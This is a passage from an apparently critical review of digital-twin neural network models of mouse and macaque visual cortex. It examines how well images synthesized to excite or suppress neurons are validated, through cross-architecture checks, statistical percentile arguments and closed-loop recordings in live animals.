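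The researchers used the evaluators to predict responses to all four kinds of image, then compared these with the predicted responses to 200,000 reference images of matched size and contrast. In both areas, the MEIs and MAIs consistently ranked in the top percentiles, and the LEIs and LAIs in the lowest. The researchers show the full distributions but give no average percentile or share of neurons in the text, and no separate accuracy score for the evaluators.

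### How much agreement a high percentile requires

An image can reach a high percentile on the evaluator even if the two models agree only moderately. Suppose their predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ across the reference images and follow a joint normal distribution. If the generator's favorite image lies $z$ standard deviations above its mean prediction, the evaluator's typical percentile for that image is

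$$100 \times \Phi(\rho z)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best of 200,000 images typically has a $z$ of about 4.5, and the best of 75 has a $z$ of about 2.4.

| Correlation | Typical percentile of the best of 200,000 | Typical percentile of the best of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 88 |
| 0.7 | 99.9 | 95 |
| 0.9 | over 99.9 | 98 |

If the two models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.5, the generator's top image out of 200,000 would typically rank at the evaluator's 99th percentile, and it would pass the 95th for about three quarters of neurons. Real predictions are often skewed, so these figures are only a guide. Still, "top percentiles" on the evaluator seems a fairly easy standard for such an image. Meeting it rules out images that work only on one network, but doesn't show that the two models' predictions agree closely about what excites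 the neuron most.

Comparing predicted responses is stricter. A researcher can synthesize a second MEI on a copy of the evaluator, then compare the evaluator's responses to that MEI and the generator's. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues collected the data this requires for 90 V4 neurons that both architectures predicted well. They trained two separate groups of five models for each architecture, so that they could always generate images on one group and score them on another. They also compared ordinary gradient ascent with a new synthesis method based on a diffusion model. The table gives the average predicted response, grouped by scoring architecture.

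| Evaluator | Synthesis | Images made on the same architecture | Images made on the other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 twin | gradient ascent | 11.43 | 4.42 |
| ResNet50 twin | diffusion | 11.76 | 5.50 |
| Attention model | gradient ascent | 7.59 | 5.51 |
| Attention model | diffusion | 10.56 | 6.53 |

The ResNet50 twin responded to images made on the attention model only 39 to 47 percent as strongly as to images made on another ResNet50 twin. On the attention model, the corresponding range was 62 to 73 percent. An evaluator that shares the generator's architecture therefore predicts much higher responses than one that doesn't, especially if the core is fixed. This supports the choice Karantzas and colleagues made for V4 and makes their V1 check weaker than their V4 check.

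When an image gets a low score on the evaluator, either model may be wrong. If the ResNet50 twin gives the attention model's images low scores, those images may exploit an error in the attention model, or the ResNet50 twin may fail to represent something the neuron responds to. The two models' MEIs usually showed the same preferred feature, but the attention model's were about 10 percent smaller.

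### Making images look natural

The diffusion method, called energy-guided diffusion, was an attempt to keep synthesis away from adversarial images. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet and let the twin influence every step. The twin can't interpret a noisy picture, because it learned from clean ones, so the method first estimates the clean picture $\hat x_0$ from the current noisy picture $x_t$. It then adjusts the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the predicted response:

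$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) - \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\hat r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)$$

Removing the adjusted noise makes the picture more natural and makes the twin respond to it more strongly. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two effects. Increasing it moves the result from something close to a photograph toward an ordinary MEI.

As the table shows, images made this way kept more of their effect on the other architecture. The gain was 24 percent for images from the attention model and 19 percent for images from the ResNet50 twin, but most of the difference between the architectures remained. The method was also faster, taking 46 seconds per image instead of 219.

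A preference for natural-looking images is an image prior, an assumption about what images should look like that the researcher adds to the synthesis. The fixed mixture of coarse and fine detail in the V4 images of Karantzas and colleagues is a milder prior. Priors can hide a model's biases, as Pierzchlewicz and colleagues acknowledge. Without a prior, an MEI full of noise is a sign that something is wrong with the twin. With a strong prior, the same faulty twin can produce a convincing picture of an eye or a leaf, because the diffusion model supplies whatever the twin leaves undetermined. The realism of a generated image is therefore no evidence that it will excite the neuron. Generating each image at several values of $\lambda$ helps separate the twin's contribution from the prior's, since features that persist when the prior is weak are more likely to come from the twin.

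Later methods build the prior in more deeply. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates images for regions of the human brain, using scans that measure each region's average activity. It trains a network to arrange image codes around two centers, one for pictures that raise a region's activity and one for pictures that lower it. To make a new image, it moves a photograph's code toward one of the centers and uses a diffusion model to draw the result, without optimizing each image individually.

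Zhao and colleagues scored the images with a separate encoder. Images that an older diffusion method had made to lower a region's activity raised the predicted activity in four of seven regions, while the new method's images lowered it in all seven. Neither method was consistently better at raising activity. The researchers also scored images with a predictor fitted to another participant. This is possible because a region such as the fusiform face area can be found in most people, whereas a single V4 neuron has no exact counterpart in another monkey.

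### Equally accurate twins can differ inside

Retraining the same twin from a different starting point gives different weights. Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, point out that these models have far more parameters than the data can determine, so a unique best solution is unlikely. They were concerned with studies that sort neurons into types by comparing readout weights, which is only meaningful if retraining gives similar groups.

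For generated images, unstable weights are not necessarily a problem. If one twin's features are a reversible mixture $A\Phi(x)$ of another's features $\Phi(x)$, its readout can compensate exactly:

$$w \cdot \Phi(x) = \big((A^{-1})^{\top} w\big) \cdot \big(A\,\Phi(x)\big)$$

The two sets of weights may look unrelated even though they give identical predictions for every image. Differences between weights matter if the predictions also differ for the images under study.

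Researchers who follow the usual practice of averaging five models can check how much to trust a prediction, without extra work, by looking at the five models' predictions separately. Predictions of 10, 11, 11, 11 and 12 spikes for one image and 3, 6, 9, 17 and 20 for another both average 11, but the second average deserves much less trust. The spread will be too small to reflect the real uncertainty in V4, because all five models share the ResNet50 core. It will also be too small for MEIs synthesized on the average of the same five models, because those images were optimized to make that average high.

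Retraining the same architecture doesn't show how much the results depend on that architecture. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) compared eight architectures for twins of mouse V1, training each three times on the same recordings from freely moving mice. They then froze the models and tested what information their internal features contained. In one test, a linear classifier had to use those features to identify which of eight orientations a grating had, so chance accuracy was 12.5 percent.

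Two of the architectures predicted neural responses almost equally well, with mean correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The classifier got 77.6 percent of the orientations right using the first architecture's features, but only 61.4 percent using the second's. The two scored almost the same in a test of contrast detection (0.908 and 0.906). Prediction accuracy therefore doesn't determine what a twin represents internally.

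Across the eight architectures, those that predicted better tended to have features that supported better classification, with correlations of 0.79 for orientation and 0.88 for contrast. Lima and colleagues present these relationships as descriptive, and eight architectures from one family, trained on one dataset, are too few to show how general they are.

Their tests also measure what a model's features contain, not what its readouts use. A twin whose features encode orientation poorly might still rank images correctly for most neurons. Lima and colleagues suggest that two equally accurate twins may fail on different kinds of image, but they leave this to future work. A matching correlation to average is therefore not enough to treat two twins as interchangeable in a study of generated images, and the images have to go through both.

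### Errors that both models learn from the recordings

A second model can only reveal errors that the two models don't share. The predictions of the generator and the evaluator for image $x$ can be written as

$$\hat r_1(x) = r(x) + c(x) + e_1(x), \qquad \hat r_2(x) = r(x) + c(x) + e_2(x)$$

where $r$ is the neuron's true average response, $c$ the error that both models make, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the errors peculiar to each. Suppose the neuron fires 6 spikes on average, the shared error is 3, and the separate errors are 2 and −0.5. The generator predicts 11 spikes and the evaluator 8.5. The evaluator has correctly lowered the estimate, but it is still more than 40 percent too high. A search on the generator favors images for which $c + e_1$ is large, so the selected images tend to have large shared errors too.

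Karantzas and colleagues trained both models on the same recordings, so the models can share errors. If spike sorting merged two nearby cells into one, both models will learn the pair's combined preferences and predict a strong response to an image containing the features that each cell prefers. The monkeys' small eye movements blur the apparent receptive field for both models. Each training image appeared only once, so both models also learned from the same noisy spike counts, including accidental bursts. For images unlike any in the recordings, both must extrapolate from the same limited data.

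For these reasons, Karantzas and colleagues claim too much when they write that cross-model verification confirms "genuine neuronal tuning rather than model artifacts". The check makes artifacts of a single network unlikely, particularly in V4, but it can't rule out artifacts of the recordings or errors that any network trained on them would make.

The check would be stricter if the researchers fit the generator to half of the images and the evaluator to the other half, because the two would then learn from different spike counts. An accidental burst of spikes would affect only one of them. Both models would be less accurate, though, and errors such as merged cells and blurred receptive fields would remain in both halves.

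### Finding the predicted extremes among recorded responses

In their other check, Karantzas and colleagues took the test images with the highest and lowest predicted responses and looked up where the neuron's actual responses to them ranked among its recorded responses. If the twin had no information about the neuron, these ranks would be spread evenly.

The check succeeded for both the strongest and weakest responses of non-sparse neurons, but only for the strongest responses of sparse ones. A sparse neuron stays near its baseline for most images, so noise determines the order of its weakest recorded responses, and no twin could predict that order. This failure also shows that the check can give a negative result, which makes its success for non-sparse neurons more convincing.

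The recorded rank of a twin's top-predicted image partly restates the twin's correlation to average, since both come from the same predictions and recordings. According to the earlier table, the top-predicted image out of 75 should typically rank at about the 88th percentile of recorded responses for a twin with a correlation of 0.5, and at about the 95th for a twin with a correlation of 0.7. The check adds information only if the ranks are clearly higher or lower than these. Lower ranks would mean that the twin predicts strong responses less accurately than ordinary ones, which is a concern when using it to search for extreme responses.

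The main limitation is that 75 images are unlikely to include the photographs that activate a neuron most. The most activating of the 75 represents roughly the top 1 to 2 percent of photographs. The 150 images for V4 help only a little, because half are gray versions of the others. A random set of 75 photographs has a 53 percent chance of including at least one from a neuron's top 1 percent, but only a 7 percent chance of including one from the top 0.1 percent, and about a one in 1,100 chance of including one of the neuron's 15 most activating photographs.

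The difference in response can be large. For a neuron whose responses follow an exponential distribution, the strongest of 75 images would evoke about 4.9 times the mean response on average, compared with 11.4 times for the weakest of its 15 most activating photographs. The check would therefore cover less than half of the range that the twin is used to predict. MEIs are meant to evoke even stronger responses, and they differ from photographs in other ways. Images that only just pass the 95th percentile are within the range the check covers, but the check used photographs, and the twin may make errors on generated images that it doesn't make on photographs.

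The validation images could extend the check somewhat, even though the monkeys saw each one only once. If a neuron has responses to 2,000 of them, the 10 with the highest predictions are the top 0.5 percent. A single response is too noisy to be useful, but the average recorded response to all 10 can be compared with the twin's average prediction. If the recorded average is much lower, the twin overestimates responses near the top of its ranking, and its predictions for more extreme images are probably also too high.

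## What happened when predictions were tested in live animals

Researchers have shown images generated with digital twins to live mice and monkeys since at least 2018. The images usually excited the intended neurons more than control images did, although the responses often fell short of the twins' predictions. Few live tests have covered suppression, and the twins did less well in those.

### The first tests in mice and monkeys

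For their live test, Walker, Sinz and colleagues chose neurons that responded reliably and that their twin predicted reasonably well. They gave all the MEIs the same brightness and contrast, then compared each with four other images.

One comparison image was the neuron's linear receptive field, the image that most excites a simpler model which only sums weighted pixels before its output stage. Another was the best Gabor patch, a small blurred set of stripes that many textbooks treat as the ideal stimulus for V1. The other two came from 5,000 new photographs. The researchers cropped each photograph to the MEI's size and position, matched its contrast to the MEI's, and kept the crop with the highest predicted response. They also showed the uncropped photograph.

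| Control image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the MEI | Significantly more to the MEI | Significantly more to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 (76%) | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 (87%) | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 (76%) | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 (68%) | 62 | 11 |

The first row covers all five mice, and the other three come from a single mouse. The Gabor result was the most surprising for neuroscience because it contradicted the standard account of what V1 neurons prefer. The cropped photographs were a harder test of the twin. If the MEI and the crop had worked equally well for every neuron, about 4 of the 150 neurons would have significantly favored the crop by chance. The actual number was 11, so the twin probably failed to find the best image for at least a few neurons.

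The twin's predictions for the MEIs had an average correlation of 0.68 with single-trial responses. That is very high for single trials, partly because the test images included each neuron's own MEI along with MEIs made for other neurons, so the score isn't comparable with one measured on ordinary photographs.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, tried to make V4 in monkeys respond more strongly to a synthetic image than it had to any of 640 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They published this conference paper a year before their *Science* article on the same method.

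The researchers recorded from a 96-electrode array implanted in each of two monkeys. The arrays stayed in place, so they could fit a twin one day and test it on later days. One electrode can pick up several neurons, so the results are for recording sites rather than single neurons. To check that a site had not changed, they showed the same 25 pictures every day and kept only sites whose responses correlated at 0.8 or more between days, which left 62 of 75.

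For each site, the researchers synthesized five images from different random starting points. At 41 of the 62 sites, or 66 percent, at least one of the five drove a stronger response than any of the 640 pictures. Having five attempts explains very little of this, because showing five more pictures of the original kind would have produced a new highest response at fewer than 1 percent of sites. But the researchers don't report matching the contrast of the synthetic images to that of the pictures, so higher contrast may explain part of the gain.

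Bashivan and colleagues also tried to excite one site while keeping all the others at baseline. The synthesis failed for 21 of the 62 sites before they showed any images to a monkey, and only 19 sites exceeded their natural maximum. The non-target sites did respond less than they had to images made only to excite the target, so the researchers had partial control over the population.

### A same-day test of single V4 neurons

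Most twins in this literature describe single neurons. Testing one in a monkey's V4 is harder because a removable probe can't return to the same cell the next day. In the V4 study that used a cutoff of 0.3, Willeke and colleagues therefore recorded the neurons, trained the twins, made the images and tested them all in one day.

The monkey first completed 600 trials of 15 photographs each, with about 7,500 photographs shown once and the 75 test photographs shown 20 times each. The researchers then restarted the recording and left it running while they sorted the spikes and trained the twins, which took about two minutes per model. They chose the six neurons whose responses the twins predicted best and synthesized MEIs for them.

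The controls came from 5,000 photographs not used in training. The researchers cropped each photograph to the outlines of ten versions of a neuron's MEI, which gave 50,000 crops per neuron, and adjusted the contrast to match. They kept the seven crops with the highest predicted responses. These controls were demanding because the twin predicted that they would excite the neuron too, and many looked like the MEI.

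The monkey then saw 48 images, made up of one MEI and seven control crops for each of the six neurons. The recordings therefore include each neuron's responses to its own eight images and to the 40 chosen for the other five. The paper gives the number of repeats as 10 in one place and 20 in another, but this hardly changes the ceiling for a typical V4 neuron.

The analysis covers 55 neurons, all from one monkey, out of a possible 144 (six from each of 24 sessions). Most of the rest were dropped because the researchers could not confirm that a neuron in the second recording was the same cell as in the first. To check, they sorted the spikes from the first recording alone, then sorted both recordings together. They accepted a match if at least 95 percent of a neuron's spikes in one sorting went to the same unit in the other, and vice versa. This gave 82 matches.

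They also required each neuron's average responses to the 75 test photographs to correlate at 0.5 or higher between the two recordings. Another 27 neurons failed. Noise probably explains few of these failures, because two sets of averages over 20 repeats should correlate at about 0.91 for a neuron with an explainable variance of 0.33, and at 0.51 even for one with an explainable variance of 0.05. More likely, the spike sorting had matched two different cells, or the neuron's responses had changed within hours.

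Excluding these neurons makes sense for testing whether a twin describes the cell it was trained on, but the 55 that remain had unusually good twins and unusually stable responses. The researchers do not report how well the MEIs worked for the 27 neurons that failed only the response check. Those results would have shown how much the finding depends on that check.

In the final sample, neurons responded more strongly on average to their own MEI than to their own control photographs, and more strongly to those controls than to MEIs made for other neurons. All these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The MEIs were therefore specific to their neurons rather than generally exciting patterns. The paper plots the responses as fractions of each neuron's peak, but the text doesn't give the size of the MEI's average advantage.

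The mean correlation to average across neurons was 0.61 on both the test photographs (standard deviation 0.11) and the closed-loop images (standard deviation 0.20). The researchers conclude that the twins generalized to synthetic images. The equal means support this, but the two scores measure somewhat different things.

A twin could do well on the 48 images by separating the eight that belonged to its neuron from the rest. A twin that could do only this, and could not rank the images within either group, would still reach a correlation of 0.61 if the average responses to the two groups differed by about two standard deviations of the responses within a group. A correlation on such a set is therefore weaker evidence that a twin can predict fine distinctions than the same correlation on random photographs.

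The scores also varied more across neurons on the closed-loop images than on photographs. If they were roughly normally distributed, about 15 percent of these neurons scored below 0.4 on the closed-loop images, compared with 3 percent on photographs. Having 48 images instead of 75 explains only a small part of this difference. The twin was therefore clearly worse for some neurons on the closed-loop images, even though all of these neurons had passed a strict selection on photographs.

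The predicted firing rates were also inaccurate for some neurons, probably because their overall firing drifted slowly during the day. A steady drift has little effect on which image gets the strongest response, since the researchers showed the images in random order. But it would affect a claim that an image drives a neuron to a particular number of spikes, or below its baseline.

### The reviewers' objections

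The journal *eLife* published two reviews alongside the paper. Both reviewers accepted that the MEIs excited the neurons, but their main concern was the reliance on a single architecture, ResNet50. The paper reports that V4 neurons fall into groups that resemble the units of artificial vision networks. One reviewer said this reasoning might be "a bit circular", because such a network had produced the neurons' preferred images. The other asked, "is ResNet just re-stating what it already knows?" and suggested trying vision transformers and networks trained without labels.

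The first reviewer also noted that the closed-loop sample was small and asked how the results might change with better twins. The second worried that the probe could make neurons recorded together look more alike than they are, because its contacts share an electrical reference. In June 2026, *eLife* still marked the paper as not revised and showed no author reply.

The live test partly answers the objection about architecture. If the MEIs had reflected only the biases of ResNet50, they would not have excited neurons in the animal more than closely matched photographs did. However, those photographs were chosen using the same twin. The result shows that this twin can find images that strongly excite the neurons, but leaves open whether another architecture would have found better or different ones.

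The live test also doesn't settle the question about circularity. The methods list the closed-loop neurons separately from the 1,244 neurons in the main dataset, and the researchers trained those neurons' digital twins on fewer, lower-resolution photographs. They based the functional groups on MEIs for 889 neurons in the main dataset but never showed those MEIs to the neurons themselves. The live test supports the method used to generate those images, but each image is still a prediction.

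### Asking for more than one exciting image

An MEI is one image that a neuron responds to strongly, but it does not show which changes the neuron would tolerate. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) synthesized 20 images for each V1 neuron that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at 85 percent or more of the response to the MEI. They call these images varied exciting inputs, or VEIs.

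The researchers tested VEIs on 500 neurons in eight mice, showing each of a neuron's 20 images once. The average response was 75 ± 3 percent of the response to the MEI, significantly below the 85 percent the twin had predicted. A shortfall is expected from the way the images were made. The synthesis made them increasingly different from one another until the predicted response fell to its lower limit, which favors changes that reduce the real response more than the twin predicts.

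In two of the mice, the researchers showed individual VEIs 20 times each. Only 274 of 1,490 images, or 18 percent, evoked a response significantly below 85 percent of the MEI's, and only 3 percent did after correction for multiple comparisons. These percentages underestimate how many images missed the 85 percent target, because a response measured 20 times is still noisy and many real shortfalls would not reach significance. The researchers' power analysis suggests that a typical VEI evoked between 64 and 73 percent of the MEI's response.

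Such responses are still unusually strong, since the twin predicts that only 0.17 percent of 41 million natural image patches would exceed 64 percent of the MEI's response. The researchers also tested images that were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the VEIs. Those made by randomly changing the MEI evoked 55 percent of the response to VEIs, and natural patches evoked 63 percent. The twin had therefore learned which changes a neuron tolerates, and similarity to the MEI alone could not have predicted them.

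The team then used live recordings to choose between two short descriptions of these neurons. In the first, a neuron responds to a texture wherever it appears in the receptive field. In the second, a neuron responds to any piece of a texture in one part of its receptive field but needs a fixed pattern in the rest. Images built from the first description evoked 31 percent of the response to VEIs, and images built from the second evoked 86 percent. Removing the fixed part from the MEI reduced the response to 74 percent, and removing the variable part reduced it to 33 percent.

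This is close to the live test that the language study by Lad and colleagues lacks. The difference between 31 and 86 percent shows how much a plausible description can miss. Many V1 neurons respond to textures, and a percentile score might not have distinguished the two accounts so clearly.

Ding, Tran and colleagues mostly tested neurons with especially varied VEIs. They found similar results in a random sample of all the reliable, well-predicted neurons, which made up about 79 percent of those imaged. In three more mice, they generated the images with a twin trained indirectly, through a model of the animal's responses to video. Neurons responded to the VEIs from that twin 80 percent as strongly as to the MEI. Other researchers have run live loops in mice to study contextual modulation, which is how the area around a neuron's receptive field affects its response to what lies inside it.

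### When the neuron guides the search

An image can fail in the animal even when the twin is accurate, because the image generator may be unable to draw what the neuron prefers or the recording may be unstable. Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did not use a twin. They showed a monkey a batch of generated images, measured the neuron's firing, and let a search algorithm use those measurements to propose the next batch.

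Each experiment ran two searches side by side with different generators. DeePSim makes abstract, texture-like images, and BigGAN makes realistic pictures of objects. The researchers counted a search as successful if firing rose significantly above its level in the first two batches. The table shows the results for 154 experiments in two monkeys, at a significance level of 1 percent. PIT is the posterior inferotemporal cortex, which comes after V4 in the visual pathway.

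| Area | Experiments | Texture generator succeeded | Object generator succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 (97%) | 20 (53%) |
| PIT | 106 | 67 (63%) | 65 (61%) |

In all ten V1 experiments, the realistic generator failed while the texture generator succeeded at the same recording sites. Ten experiments are few, but such a one-sided result is hard to attribute to chance. Lad and colleagues used Imagen, which also makes realistic pictures, and this may be one reason their generated images suited V4 better than V1. However, Imagen is much newer than BigGAN and can draw plain stripes on request, which BigGAN can't easily do.

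The table also indicates how often live searches fail for reasons other than a twin's errors. In PIT, more than a third of the searches with either generator did not raise the neuron's firing significantly. A twin that succeeds for two thirds of neurons in such an area might be doing about as well as the experiment allows.

### Live tests of suppression

All the experiments so far were meant to raise a neuron's response. Even when Bashivan and colleagues tried to control a whole population, they aimed only to hold the other sites at baseline. Testing what Lad and colleagues and Karantzas and colleagues claim about suppression would require images designed to push firing below baseline.

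The best live evidence comes from digital twins of macaque V4, described in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers alternated between recording and training, using each round of recordings to improve the model and the improved model to plan the next round. They then compressed the resulting 60-million-parameter network into small models with similar accuracy and about 5,000 times fewer parameters. The large model predicted neural responses more than 30 percent better than its competitors, according to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*.

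The same article shows pictures that drove responses "well beyond the response range for normal images", but the caption attributes these responses to the AI models, so they are predictions, not recordings. In later sessions, the group also showed the monkeys images chosen by the models. *A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) extended those sessions to suppression.

Gondur and colleagues ran 500,000 photographs through each compact model and kept the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest predicted responses (twelve of each for the second monkey). In the next session, the monkeys saw these photographs mixed with about 750 random ones. Both animals had implanted arrays, and some of the recorded units probably combined signals from several neurons.

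The electrodes could shift slightly between sessions, so the researchers had to match the models to the neurons again. They used each model to predict every neuron's responses to the random photographs, paired the model and neuron with the best fit, then repeated this with the remaining models and neurons. They did not use responses to the selected photographs for the matching, which keeps the test fair. But a model could still be paired with a different neuron that responded similarly. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can find suppressing images for a neuron that it predicts well, which may not be the neuron it was trained on.

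For the typical neuron, the median response to the exciting photographs was at the 98.5th percentile of responses to random photographs, and the median response to the suppressing photographs was at the 5.5th percentile. Randomly chosen photographs would give the 50th percentile, so the twins clearly found images that suppress V4 neurons as well as images that excite them. The results were closer to the extreme for excitation than for suppression.

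The median percentile across neurons was 5.5, so at least half of the neurons missed the bottom 5 percent. In the study by Lad and colleagues, nearly all V4 neurons reached that level on the twin. The two results are not directly comparable, because Lad and colleagues counted only each neuron's best image, whereas Gondur and colleagues took the median of ten or twelve photographs. Noise in Gondur and colleagues' recordings also pulls the percentiles toward the middle. Still, the twin had predicted that the photographs shown to the animals would be the most suppressing of half a million, so a median of 5.5 is somewhat disappointing.

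A low percentile doesn't by itself show suppression, since a neuron might just fail to respond. Gondur and colleagues therefore compared firing during each image with firing during the gray screen that followed it. Across neurons, firing was significantly lower during the suppressing images. This is better evidence, but a neuron may fire more than usual just after suppression ends, so a gray screen shown well away from any image would give a cleaner baseline.

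The researchers also tested synthetic images. Synthetic and natural exciting images drove the neurons about equally well, but natural suppressing images worked better than synthetic ones. The twins usually predict lower responses to synthetic suppressing images than to those found by searching photographs, so their ranking was wrong for suppression. One would expect this result if synthesis had exploited errors in the twins. This is a reason to trust the natural suppressing image (LAI) more than the synthetic one (LEI) until someone has tested both on the neuron in question.

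The result for excitation seems to conflict with the mouse and V4 experiments, in which MEIs beat the best photographs. The number of photographs searched may explain the difference. Walker, Sinz and colleagues and the V4 team both searched only 5,000 photographs for their controls. Gondur and colleagues searched 500,000 and found that the best predicted response rises by a roughly constant amount each time the collection grows by the same factor. An MEI's advantage over the best photograph therefore depends on how many photographs the researchers searched.

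### Accuracy on photographs and success in the animal

Researchers who set a cutoff on correlation to average assume, plausibly, that twins with higher scores produce images that work better in the animal. The live experiments provide little direct evidence for this because they mostly tested neurons with good twins. The V4 team plotted each neuron's score on photographs against its score on the closed-loop images but reported only the two averages. A relationship would have been very hard to detect with 55 neurons, because the selected neurons' scores on photographs varied little and much of that variation was sampling error.

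The normal-distribution estimate for a generator and an evaluator also works for a twin and its neuron, with correlation to average replacing the correlation between the two models. Out of 500,000 photographs, the ten with the highest predicted responses lie about 4.2 standard deviations above the twin's mean prediction. In the animal, these photographs should reach about the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses if the twin's correlation is 0.4, and about the 99th if it is 0.6.

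The percentiles that Gondur and colleagues measured are fairly consistent with this. The 98.5th percentile is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a correlation of about 0.5, and the 5.5th is 1.6 below it, which implies just under 0.4. Both are ordinary scores for V4. The calculation is crude, particularly for suppression, because real responses are skewed and can't fall below zero. But it suggests that a twin at the usual cutoff of 0.4 can be used to find photographs that excite its neuron strongly, though well short of the extremes the twin predicts.

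The calculation assumes the twin is as accurate on the selected images as on ordinary photographs. That assumption can fail for synthetic images, and twins with the same score may then perform very differently. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, tested this in five macaques, recording from V3, V4 and the anterior inferotemporal cortex. The team showed the monkeys about 1,000 photographs, then fitted twins overnight using ten existing image networks, including AlexNet and several versions of ResNet and the vision transformer.

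The team used each twin to alter ten starting photographs so that the neuron would fire at 11 chosen levels, from below its natural range to above it. In the next session, they checked whether the real neuron fired at those levels. This is a broader test than an MEI, because a twin can be right about one image that strongly excites the neuron and still mispredict the neuron's weaker responses.

Apart from AlexNet, most of the networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but their images looked different and did not control the neurons equally well. The ResNet and vision transformer trained on deliberately altered photographs controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 between intended and recorded responses at some recording sites. Their images emphasized shapes, while the other networks' images emphasized textures. The V4 twins of Karantzas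 and colleagues and of Willeke and colleagues use a ResNet50 that was also trained on altered photographs, which counts in their favor. Wang reports the result in a conference abstract without separate figures for each network, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

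## Using a twin or a validation from another dataset

Researchers who can't run a live test often rely on another group's related work. They may reuse that group's twin, apply a twin to images unlike those it was trained on, or cite a live test of a similar twin to support their own. Lad and colleagues did all three. They ran Imagen's pictures through twins that Franke and colleagues (2026) had built for *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, and cited the same-day live test of V4 neurons as a reason to trust the predictions.

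### Citing someone else's live test

Lad and colleagues give two reasons for confidence in results they didn't test in an animal. They kept only neurons with a correlation to average above 0.4, and live experiments had already validated "digital twins of comparable architecture". The architectures are comparable for V4, where both twins use the same kind of ResNet50 core and take their features from the same stage. But the two studies differ in most other ways.

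| | Lad and colleagues, V4 | Lad and colleagues, V1 | Same-day live test, V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | ResNet50, fixed | first layer of ConvNeXt, adjusted on the recordings | ResNet50, fixed |
| Color of the images | color | gray | gray |
| Images under test | Imagen pictures made from descriptions | Imagen pictures made from descriptions | MEIs and cropped photographs |
| Kind of response | excitation and suppression | excitation and suppression | excitation |
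| Neurons | 205 | 438 | 55, all from one monkey |
| Correlation to average | above 0.4 | above 0.4 | 0.61 on average |
| Source of the responses | the twin | the twin | the neuron |

The match is weakest for V1. The live test included no V1 neurons and no ConvNeXt core, so it matches neither the brain area nor the architecture for 438 of the 643 neurons in the language study. Lad and colleagues have separate support for V1, because they gave the language model no information about the area, yet the descriptions of V1 neurons mention oriented edges, stripe width and contrast, consistent with decades of recordings. This suggests that the method finds the right kind of feature in V1, but it doesn't show that any particular description is correct.

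The live test in V4 used gray images, so it provides no evidence about the colors in the descriptions. A twin could be right about a neuron's preferred shape but wrong about its preferred color, and the test would not reveal the error.

The live test didn't cover suppression either. Gondur and colleagues' experiment is a closer match, but they used different networks and had more success with natural photographs than with synthesized images. A study that makes claims about both excitation and suppression may need to cite a different live test for each.

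The difference between synthesized and text-generated images is probably less serious. Most images in the live test were cropped photographs, and the twin's predictions had to hold for these as well as for the MEIs. Imagen's pictures look more like photographs than MEIs do. The V4 team also changed its synthesis method after 16 of the 24 sessions and had similar success with both versions.

### How well the twins in the live test predicted their neurons

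The accuracy of the tested neurons matters more, because Lad and colleagues use the live test to support twins that only had to score above 0.4. Scores in the live test averaged 0.61. If they were roughly normally distributed, only one or two of the 55 neurons scored below 0.4, and about seven scored between 0.4 and 0.5. With so few low-scoring neurons, the test provides little evidence about whether images generated for a neuron at 0.42 would work.

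Neurons near the cutoff are probably much more common in the language study. If the scores of Lad and colleagues' V4 neurons were distributed like those in the V4 team's larger dataset, about a third of the neurons above the cutoff would score between 0.4 and 0.5, and nearly two thirds would score below 0.61, the average in the live test.

Lad and colleagues could make the comparison fairer without new recordings by counting how many of their 205 V4 neurons score above 0.5. The live test probably included about 46 neurons in that range, so it reasonably supports twins of that quality. For the remaining neurons, the evidence is the twin's own score on photographs.

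### Carrying a core to a new animal

Reusing part of a twin from another dataset can be safer than reusing a validation. Ding, Fahey and colleagues needed twins for the MICrONS mouse, but could not show it more images because researchers had sectioned its brain for electron microscopy after the recordings. They used the mouse foundation model, whose core had been trained on natural videos shown to eight other mice. They froze this core and fitted the rest of the model to the MICrONS mouse's recordings.

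Each neuron's readout therefore came from its own responses, and only the shared features came from other animals. If those features didn't suit a neuron, its twin would predict its held-out responses poorly and get a low score. A core trained on other animals is therefore fairly easy to check in a new animal, at least for the kind of stimulus in the test set. A live validation from another dataset has no comparable check, because the new neurons' responses to the generated images weren't recorded.

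A good score on natural video doesn't guarantee that everything computed from the twin is right. Ding, Fahey and colleagues therefore applied the same modeling procedure to other mice and compared three properties of the twins with recordings.

The first was signal correlation, which measures how similarly two neurons respond across a set of stimuli. The MICrONS recordings contained only six ten-second clips with repeats, or 120 data points per neuron at half-second intervals. The twin could predict responses to 250 new clips, giving 5,000 points. To find out which estimate was better, the researchers showed three other mice 36 clips, ten times each. They used 30 clips as a benchmark and the other six to imitate the MICrONS recordings. The twin's signal correlations were closer to the benchmark than those calculated from the six recorded clips, even though none of the 36 clips had been used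 to train or test the twin.

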